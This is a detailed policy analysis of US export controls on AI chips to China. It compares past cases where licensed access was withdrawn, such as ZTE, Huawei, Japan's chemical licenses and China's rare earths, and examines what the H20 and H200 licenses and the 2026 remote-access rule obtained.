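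Rapid technical change makes any fixed limit outdated. Consumer products are already catching up with the rules, as workstations did in the 1990s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game card, exceeded a performance limit that BIS set in October 2023, and the company made a slower version for China. But rapid change also makes installed chips obsolete sooner, which gives a buyer more reason to fear losing the next delivery. The gap between countries' models can close faster than the gap between their chips. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. This is a reason to doubt that leads in AI last long, but it doesn't show that chip controls fail.

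China is strong in chip design but weaker in manufacturing. Its engineers have been designing processors for the largest supercomputers for more than a decade. TaihuLight needed about 41,000 chips, which its makers could produce with a fairly old process. By November 2026 BIS had approved more than twenty times that number of AI chips for China, and the best of them require much more advanced factories. A refused license delayed one supercomputer by over a year, even though NUDT needed only tens of thousands of replacement chips. Cutting off a whole AI industry could cause a longer delay, provided that the controls on chipmaking equipment hold.

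## Comparing with cases where licensed access was withdrawn or threatened

The builders of Tianhe-2 were denied an upgrade they had not yet received. A buyer with a revocable license is more exposed, because it may already have built its products or data centers around supplies that can be cut off. Since 2010 the United States, Japan and China have each cut off, threatened or restored access of this kind. These cases resemble the H200 licenses more closely than the Cold War cases do, although most concern goods other than AI chips.

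### ZTE's three months without American parts

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, spent years supplying Iran with American technology in breach of US sanctions. It settled with Washington in March 2017, paying $892 million and accepting a suspended denial order, which would bar it from receiving anything covered by US export rules. BIS could activate the order at any time in the next seven years if ZTE broke the settlement. ZTE then told the US government that it had disciplined the employees responsible. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), it had instead given them bonuses, and BIS activated the order on April 15, 2018.

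ZTE bought up to 30% of its components from the United States, according to TechRadar's *ZTE predicts return to profitability after difficult 2018*, and could not quickly replace them. Less than four weeks after losing access to them, it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased", as quoted in DW's *Chinese telecoms giant ZTE fears collapse*.

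In June ZTE accepted Washington's terms. It paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. It also agreed to pay for compliance coordinators, chosen by BIS and answerable to it, to monitor the company for ten years. A new suspended denial order runs for the same ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July, shortly after the escrow deposit. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in Bloomberg's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

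ZTE closed nine subsidiaries and lost 6.98 billion yuan ($1.04 billion) in 2018, after a profit of 4.6 billion the year before, according to Caixin Global's *Clash With Washington Drove ZTE $1 Billion Into the Red Last Year* (2019). The fine explains most of the loss, but revenue also fell by about a fifth, to 85.5 billion yuan. ZTE would not have survived refusing the terms, so accepting them was the obvious choice.

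The threat of the 2017 order alone had not stopped ZTE from deceiving the US government, perhaps because the company expected nobody to find out, or because it doubted that Washington would close a company with about 75,000 employees. That doubt was partly justified. President Trump announced in May that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, and although the Senate voted in June to restore the ban, Congress later dropped the measure. If Trump expected a favor from Beijing in return, there is little sign that he got one. Less than two weeks after the ban ended, Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because Chinese regulators had still not approved it.

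ZTE kept buying American chips and returned to profit in 2019, while the push for substitutes came from the Chinese government. Eleven days after the denial order, Xi toured a memory chip plant in Wuhan and called for faster breakthroughs. The state's main chip investment fund raised a second round of 204 billion yuan in 2019, about 50% more than its first. By then Washington had also restricted sales to Huawei, so the ZTE case alone doesn't explain the increase.

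### Huawei lost its chips twice

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, a much larger maker of phones and network equipment, on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license. BIS offered no settlement terms that would take Huawei off the list. Within days it issued a temporary license, renewed until August 2020, that mainly covered the upkeep of existing networks and phones. The license protected Huawei's customers, including rural American phone companies, but did not let Huawei buy parts for new products.

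At first Huawei could still get its best phone processors, the Kirin series, which it designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. In 2020 BIS extended its controls to chips made abroad for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Huawei's revenue reached a record 891 billion yuan that year. In 2021 it fell 29%, or roughly 258 billion yuan, according to figures in the Deccan Herald.

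BIS then let part of the trade resume. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 113 licenses for Huawei's suppliers, or 69% of the applications, according to Freifeld and Alper's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The licenses were worth $61 billion, nearly half of Huawei's 2020 revenue, but actual sales were probably far smaller because a license only sets a maximum. Qualcomm could sell Huawei processors for 4G phones but not for 5G, and Intel could sell it laptop chips. This was an early version of the policy of selling China chips slightly worse than the best. In 2023 Huawei bought more than 40 million Qualcomm chipsets, according to Fierce Network's *Intel and Qualcomm hit by latest mobile Huawei export ban*.

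Licensed access did not keep Huawei from replacing foreign-made chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a new Kirin processor, made in China by SMIC on a 7-nanometer process, one generation behind the chip TSMC had made for it in 2020. The replacement took about three years, and Huawei was buying licensed Qualcomm chips for most of that time. SMIC's suppliers had licenses too. In the same five months that BIS approved the $61 billion in licenses for Huawei, it approved 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers, more than nine in ten of the applications. Those licenses excluded equipment needed only for the most advanced chips, but SMIC made the 7-nanometer processor with Dutch and American tools that could also make older chips.

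Some members of Congress wanted BIS to go further. In March 2023 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS seemed to deny Huawei few licenses, if any, and asked whether it would revoke the existing ones (McCaul, 2023). BIS revoked Qualcomm's and Intel's on May 7, 2024. McCaul told Hawkins and Wasson (2024), in *Huawei's licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked*, that the aim was to prevent China from developing advanced AI. That is denial, and it leaves the target no concession it could make to keep its access. Qualcomm kept its financial forecast because it already expected its sales to Huawei to end, while Intel issued a revenue warning. By July BIS had revoked eight licenses that year, according to Alper (2024), in *Biden revoked 8 licenses for China's Huawei in 2024, document shows*. The approvals BIS described to Congress covered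 items such as office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors.

Huawei's loss of TSMC in 2020 and Qualcomm in 2024 is a real example of the pattern in the invented table of the cloud company, where an early revocation is expensive and a late one costs almost nothing. Huawei's phone sales had already risen 64% in the first six weeks of 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 it led the Chinese phone market with a 21.1% share, up from 15.2% a year earlier, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). Its own 5G chips had by then reached its cheaper phones, and the research firm Counterpoint credits this for much of its growth, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：Q2中国手机出货微降，华为居首* (2026). Huawei also sells laptops with its own processors.

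In 2025, Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan, 22% of its revenue, on research, partly to get around the sanctions, and its revenue of 880.9 billion yuan was still slightly below the 2020 record, The Standard reported. The 2020 controls delayed Huawei a great deal, but five years of pressure on the company produced no known concessions.

### Japan's licenses for South Korean chipmakers

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced that its exporters would need a separate license for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals. Until then, one license could cover years of shipments. Hydrogen fluoride cleans and etches silicon wafers, photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on them, and fluorinated polyimide goes into screens. Eight months earlier, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War.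 Japan's trade ministry, METI, said it acted because South Korea's export controls were poor. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), its minister still insisted that the licenses and the labor dispute were "completely unrelated". Few in Seoul believed that, so the two governments did not agree on what Japan was asking for.

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compared Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of the same chemicals elsewhere and of similar products. Exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the first quarter of the new rules and were still reduced in 2021. The study found no clear fall for photoresist or polyimide, but its customs categories are too broad to show whether exports of the restricted types fell. The restricted kind of photoresist, for example,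 made up less than 1% of its category by weight.

Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, used finer Korean data and found that buyers' responses differed by chemical. Japan supplied about 43% of South Korea's imported hydrogen fluoride before the dispute, so Korean companies had other suppliers, and Japan's share fell to 10.9% over the next 18 months. Japan's share of photoresist imports was about 94%, which made switching much harder, so companies stockpiled. Photoresist imports from Japan rose 92% in July 2019, fell sharply in the autumn, and were back to normal after a year. Kim's model also suggests that buyers adjusted their purchases of unrestricted chemicals because they feared Japan would restrict those next.

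Photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in value. Makioka and Zhang count this as successful substitution. Kim disagrees because the Belgian supplier belonged to a Japanese company, JSR, so the six to ten months' supply Samsung was buying still used Japanese technology. Kim is right about the technology, but a factory in Belgium does not need a Japanese export license, so Tokyo lost some leverage even though a Japanese company kept the sale.

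Sources also disagree about how much Japan withheld. Kim writes that Japan never enforced any restriction. Haggard and Kim, in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, report that it approved no exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months, until mid-November 2019. Both accounts can be true if officials took that long to decide, but for a factory running day and night, such a delay has nearly the same effect as an enforced restriction.

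South Korea more than doubled its budget for materials and components, from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion in 2020, and a Korean company, Soulbrain, began making extremely pure hydrogen fluoride. Yet Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, found that Korean companies able to make the restricted chemicals expanded their factories and sold more, but did not increase their research spending. Apparently they already knew roughly how to make the chemicals but had lacked customers willing to switch. Japanese companies were also hurt. Shares of two hydrogen fluoride makers, Morita and Stella Chemifa, fell 20% and 16% within six weeks.

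The dispute lasted 44 months. On March 6, 2023, Seoul announced that a Korean foundation would pay the wartime workers, sparing the Japanese companies. Ten days later, METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) announced the return of bulk licenses, citing better Korean export controls and Seoul's decision to drop a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Tokyo got most of what it seems to have wanted. But South Korea had elected a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who wanted better relations with Japan anyway, and Korean chipmakers had long since adapted to the controls. On Hufbauer and colleagues' scale, the result would score 3 or 4 and the contribution of the controls at most 2, so the case would count as a failure.

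### China's rare earths, in 2010 and 2025

In 2010, China mined well over 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and other products. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese patrol ships near islands both countries claim. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officials were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. Japan released the captain on September 24, and shipments recovered by late November.

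The evidence that coercion quickly succeeded here is weak, though the episode is often described that way. Beijing denied that there was an embargo, and reports of one surfaced only days before the release, when Japan was under other diplomatic pressure as well. China had also cut its export quotas for every country that summer, so it is hard to tell what it did to Japan in particular.

Afterwards, Japan's government and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, and China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the decade. But prices, which had soared in 2011, collapsed, and the American producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Chinese rare earths were cheap again, and most buyers went back to them. So a seller that threatens to cut off supply can keep its leverage if its product is then cheap enough to drive competing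 suppliers out of business before buyers need them.

China used the same leverage against the United States fifteen years later. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. In May, Ford halted an assembly plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets. China reportedly limited many of the licenses it then granted to six months, so buyers would have to reapply.

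Washington responded by looking for exports to withhold. In late May BIS told the main makers of chip design software to stop selling to China without a license. According to Makioka and Zhang, American companies supply about 85% of this software worldwide, and engineers can't design an advanced chip without it. Rhodium Group classes this restriction as transactional, unlike the controls on chipmaking equipment. BIS lifted it in early July, after talks in London about rare earths.

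The United States also reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 that month. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that this was part of the deal to get magnets, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier assured senators that the United States would not trade chips for magnets. Rhodium Group reads the reversal as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure worked. Lutnick's remark supports that reading, although Nvidia had also been lobbying for the reversal.

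The pattern repeated in the autumn. On September 29 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, closing a loophole that let listed companies buy through subsidiaries. On October 9 China announced much broader rare earth controls, which would have covered even some products made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea on October 30, the US suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut one of its tariffs from 20% to 10%. China agreed to buy American soybeans and suspended the October controls for a year, but kept the licensing it had introduced in April.

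Each government mostly withdrew measures it had imposed within the previous few months. Washington kept its controls on chipmaking equipment, and Beijing kept its first set of licenses. That fits Drezner's prediction that rivals make moderate concessions when a standoff would hurt them badly. It also suggests that controls imposed only to be traded away may return relations to roughly where they started while leaving buyers on both sides more nervous.

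The United States then tried to avoid what had happened to Molycorp. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. A price floor helps a substitute supplier stay in business when the dominant seller cuts its price. China could offer its chipmakers the same guarantee if American chips became cheap and plentiful.

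### G42 and its Chinese partners

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, develops language models and runs large data centers. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In 2023 G42's data centers contained Huawei equipment, and its investment fund owned a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That year BIS began requiring licenses to ship the best AI chips to the region, and American officials made clear that G42's links to China were an obstacle to getting them.

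G42 quickly decided to move away from China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Two months later G42 said it had sold its investments in China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement backed by the US and UAE governments.

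The reward came slowly and went first to Microsoft. Under licenses from the Biden administration, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, and in September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of about 60,000 more. In November 2025, nearly two years after Xiao's announcement, the Commerce Department allowed G42 itself to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Rhodium Group reported that a 2025 agreement between the US and the UAE was supposed to keep Chinese suppliers out of the UAE's new data centers, though Washington had not published the terms.

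This is the best evidence that conditional access to chips can change what an AI developer does. The change was specific, it followed the pressure closely, and Xiao said G42 made it because it had to choose. G42 also had few alternatives, since as late as mid-2025 Huawei was reportedly offering customers in the region only a few thousand of its AI chips, far too few for the data centers G42 planned.

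However, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees, reportedly took over G42's Chinese investments, so some of the ties may have moved rather than ended. Outsiders also can't easily check what equipment is in G42's buildings. The conditions concerned G42's partners and suppliers. They did not require G42 to train its models differently or test them for dangerous abilities, and nobody seems to have asked for that.

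### What the successful demands had in common

For each case, the table shows whether the seller made a specific demand that the target could meet, whether the target had a substitute in the short run, and whether the two sides were friendly.

| Case | Demand the target could meet | Short-run substitute | Relationship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | Yes: fines, new managers, monitors | None | Hostile | ZTE met every term in under three months |
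| Huawei, 2019–24 | None | None in 2020; its own chip by 2023 | Hostile | No concession; years of lost sales |
| Chemicals for South Korea, 2019–23 | Unclear | Good for one chemical, poor for another | Friendly but strained | Settled after 44 months and a change of president |
| Rare earths, 2010 | Yes: free the captain | None | Tense | Captain freed; cause disputed |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Yes: withdraw recent measures | Almost none | Hostile | Recent measures dropped or suspended |
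| G42, 2023–25 | Yes: cut ties to China | Very few | Friendly | Mostly complied |

ZTE and Huawei are the most useful cases to compare. Both were Chinese telecom companies that depended on American technology and had no substitute when they were cut off. ZTE was given terms for regaining access and met them, but Huawei was given none, so its only sensible response was to spend heavily on replacing what it had lost. The comparison is imperfect because Washington regarded Huawei itself as the threat, which better compliance could not have changed, and because Huawei had far more money to spend on a replacement.

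Hostile relationships did not prevent concessions, but they seem to have limited them. ZTE paid money and removed managers, and in 2025 the United States withdrew measures that were months old. Neither gave up a program it considered vital to its security. G42, the friendly target, made a more lasting change by cutting ties with business partners and an entire line of suppliers.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of three features, especially because the clearest successes had both a specific demand and no substitute. The six are also famous cases, so the selection effect that biases the sanctions counts applies here too.

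These cases still justify different starting estimates for different demands. One in ten remains a reasonable estimate of the chance that Beijing would make a major political concession, since no government in the table gave up anything of that size. ZTE and G42 suggest a chance closer to one in two that a company would obey specific rules to keep its supplies, provided it expects the seller to check. ZTE broke its promises when it was only threatened, and it accepted monitors only after BIS had shown that it would act.

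The nine certifications in the January 2026 rule are mostly demands of this kind. A Chinese cloud company can screen its customers, report remote users and guard its data center. But it cannot side with the United States, as G42 did, because it needs Beijing's permission to operate and Chinese law obliges it to help the state's intelligence services when asked. If Chinese officials wanted the computing power for the military, the company would have to break either its license conditions or Chinese law, and only the Chinese government can imprison its managers.

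## Checking what the AI chip licenses for China obtained

Chinese buyers need Beijing's permission as well as Washington's, and since 2025 Beijing has rejected most of the chips that Washington was willing to license. Nvidia, the main seller, has also stopped shipping, although Washington had not announced a revocation. To judge what the licenses obtained, we have to check, for each decision to grant or withdraw access, what Washington wanted in return, from whom, and whether it got it.

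### Limits that Nvidia designed around

When BIS introduced its AI chip controls in October 2022, it gave China's military modernization as the main reason. The rule required a license only for chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. Nvidia then made versions of its chips with the same arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB a second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Chinese companies could buy both without a license.

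A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule. It dropped the link-speed test and controlled chips based on their TPP and their TPP per square millimeter, criteria that covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then made the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's and just under a threshold of 2,400. Its memory bandwidth was 4,000 GB a second, higher than the H100's, so the H20 was good for running trained models even though it was weak for training them.

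Neither rule let Chinese laboratories or Beijing obtain the H100 by promising something in return, so it makes no sense to say that the rules failed to win concessions. But they made later bargaining harder. The reduced chips needed no license, so Washington had nothing to revoke when it wanted to stop them. It had to write a new requirement, which fell on a seller and buyers who had complied with the old one.

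### The H20: blocked, reopened, then refused

When BIS required a license for the H20 in April 2025, it named no condition for lifting the requirement. The first sign of an exchange came in July, when the US government reopened sales and Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the decision to Chinese rare earth magnets. Magnet exports recovered that summer, but China announced wider controls in October.

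In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales in China of the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308. The deal required nothing of the Chinese buyers. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In the quarter when the government imposed the license requirement, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, and 15% of that would have been about $690 million.

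Beijing was meanwhile discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. On July 31 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden features for tracking it or shutting it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. Over the following weeks officials pressed companies to justify their H20 orders, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers addicted had offended senior leaders. In September the regulator told the largest internet companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced performance, which needed no American license.

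Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter that included the April notice. The government's 15% share of the $50 million would have been about $7.5 million, but Nvidia had said in August that the government had not published a regulation for collecting its share.

### The H200, for a payment of 25%

In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. Beijing had no reason to regret refusing the H20, but the offer doesn't prove that the refusal led to it, because Nvidia had been lobbying for months and Trump had met Xi Jinping in October.

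The US government collects the 25% payment as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them into the United States and pay 25% before sending them on to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips go through the United States first.

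So the payment again came from the seller, or from the buyers if Nvidia raised its prices. The conditions of the January 2026 rule, such as screening remote users, applied to exporters and Chinese companies, and the US government published no demand on the Chinese government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) justified the new review policy by the need to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. That justification is about American industry and includes nothing that China should do.

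### From 3.4 million requests to tens of thousands of chips

On November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast released license records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to China, and BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The figures come from a BIS summary dated May 11 that covers the period since December 2025, so they leave out any later approvals, such as those Reuters reported in July for a unit of ZTE and two other companies.

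On December 19, less than two weeks after Trump's announcement and before BIS had written its new rule, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. BIS eventually approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) objects to approving sales to them, and also accuses Nvidia of asking to rely on possible smuggling fronts to make its sales. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The list does not itself ban exports, so BIS broke no rule by approving the licenses. But exporters have to certify that the chips are not for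 military use, and it is hard to see how BIS could be confident of that when the Pentagon ties the buyer to the Chinese military.

BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped". Two months later Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first Chinese import permits only in August. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25.

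Nvidia did not say how many chips that was. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), a university's purchasing notice of October 21 listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $67,000 at 6.5 yuan to the dollar. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 36,000 chips.

The university was paying a reseller in a market short of chips, so Nvidia probably received much less per chip and sold more of them. The price before the shortage became so severe may be a better guide. One person told Reuters that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to about 250,000 yuan, or $38,000, per chip. The last row of the table uses a round $30,000.

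| Price per chip | Basis | Chips sold for $2.4 billion | Share of the 879,868 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $67,000 | University purchase, October 2026 | 36,000 | 4% |
| $38,000 | One eighth of a server, late 2025 | 62,000 | 7% |
| $30,000 | Round figure | 80,000 | 9% |

These counts are rough because Nvidia reported revenue for its whole Hopper generation, which includes the H20 as well as the H200, and because the approvals, unlike the revenue, include AMD's chips. Still, Nvidia seems to have sold less than a tenth of what BIS had approved. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which fits that estimate.

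A third figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Reuters cited two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. Even at $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not have counted chips that its customers had yet to accept, some of the stock may have arrived by other routes, or the two people may have been wrong. The revenue figure is more reliable because Nvidia is legally liable for what it tells investors.

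### Why the chips stopped at the border

If there is a large stock of chips in Hong Kong, it is probably because American and Chinese rules treat the city differently. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a license for China can cover a delivery there. China's customs service treats Hong Kong as separate from the mainland, so the same chip needs Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

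Beijing gave that approval sparingly. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running finished models. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips Washington had licensed for ByteDance and Tencent had to stay outside mainland China.

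The H200 is better suited to training than Chinese chips are, so Beijing was admitting American chips where they were hardest to replace and reserving the rest of the market for its own industry. This is consistent with wanting the chips without depending on them. Beijing may also have been holding back permits in the hope of a better offer, perhaps one that included Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bars Nvidia from selling to China. It is unclear from the reports which motive mattered more.

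Either way, Beijing's limits reduced the number of chips that Washington could threaten to take away. If Beijing would admit at most 200,000 of the 879,868 approved chips, canceling the licenses for the other roughly 680,000 would take away only chips that China had already given up.

Reuters' sources described Chinese buyers turning to intermediaries and indirect routes, and a server price that triples in a year is good evidence that they wanted more chips than they could get. A threat to revoke the licenses would therefore have worried Chinese companies but had little effect on their government, which was already refusing the chips.

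Beijing has also had to deal with a newer chip that needs no license, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that meets the American limits. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Beijing could still block the orders, as it blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, and Washington could stop them with a single notice, as it did with the H20. If the deliveries go ahead, the threat of such a notice would probably put more pressure on Chinese companies than the threat to revoke an H200 license.

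### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had included none in its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia later said that it had stopped "despite receiving some licenses".

Several explanations for the halt are plausible. Beijing was admitting few chips, so Nvidia may have had few sales left to make. Jensen Huang, who had argued for selling to China and lobbied Trump for permission, had resigned as chief executive the week before, under scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Justice Department is investigating that company, a Singapore provider of computing power, over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's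 exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security policy and export controls on the same day as the halt. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". This suggests political risk at home played a part, but Nvidia has not said so.

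Any of three parties can therefore end a Chinese company's supply. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, Beijing held back the H200 for most of 2026, and Nvidia stopped selling it in November. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 20% chance of stopping sales in any one year, independently of the others. Sales would then last the year only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and a perfect guarantee from Washington would raise that only to 64%. A guarantee from Washington is worth less to a buyer when the other two can still stop sales, so Washington will get a smaller concession in return.

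### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't get an American chip at home could usually rent one in a data center abroad, because BIS did not count rentals as exports. The interim final rule that it published on November 19 changed this. (An interim final rule takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments on it.)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Compute becomes significant above a total of 12,000,000 TPP. The headquarters of the ultimate parent company also counts, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary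 in Singapore.

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,840, so the threshold of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. It equals about 330 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. Several Chinese internet companies had just received about 10,000 H200s each, thirteen times the threshold, so the rule is strict enough to stop large training runs at a rented site.

It leaves more room for running finished models. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, but a company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be of little use for training one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, but separate copies of a finished model can answer users without being connected. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move toward training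 models at home and running them abroad.

Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS can't repossess chips in Malaysia, but it can block the operator's next order. The US Treasury used a Macau bank against North Korea in much the same way in 2005. Operators face a clear demand that they can meet and have no good substitute for Nvidia's chips, as was the case when ZTE and G42 gave in.

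Operators seem to have reacted before the deadline. SemiAnalysis estimated that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or canceled by December 5. Some of the delayed business may return if BIS grants licenses.

The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Associated Press reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) that overseas data centers serving companies from countries such as China must now identify their end users.

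The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as keeping anyone from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The bureau also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although the bureau normally writes its own. The rule came days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang.

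So the timing was due in large part to a scandal in the United States. A Chinese laboratory that honored every term of its rental contract still stands to lose its access, and the rule doesn't explain how to regain it. Operators have a similar complaint. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", and an operator that relied on BIS's earlier position has reason to wonder how long the new one will last.

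### What Washington asked for at each step

| Decision | Demand | Made of | Delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of 2022 and 2023 | None | | |
| H20 license requirement, April 2025 | None at first | | |
| H20 reopened, July 2025 | Magnets, according to Lutnick | Beijing | Yes, until wider controls in October |
| H20 revenue share, August 2025 | 15% of sales | Nvidia and AMD | Almost nothing, for lack of sales |
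| H200 allowed, December 2025 | 25% payment | Nvidia | At most about $600 million in the quarter to October 2026 |
| H200 conditions, January 2026 | Screening of users, no military use | Exporters and Chinese buyers | No public evidence |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licenses and names of users | Data center operators | Due by February 17, 2027 |

The $600 million is 25% of Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. The tariff applies to the value of the chips when they enter the United States, which may be lower than the price Chinese customers paid.

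Only one row contains a demand on the Chinese government, and it concerned magnets. None includes a request from Washington that a Chinese laboratory change how it trains or tests its models. We can't tell from this record whether a threat to revoke chip licenses would win a concession on AI, because Washington doesn't seem to have tried it. The H200 episode, in which Washington made no public demand of Beijing and got nothing, is therefore no reason to lower the estimated one-in-ten chance of a major political concession.

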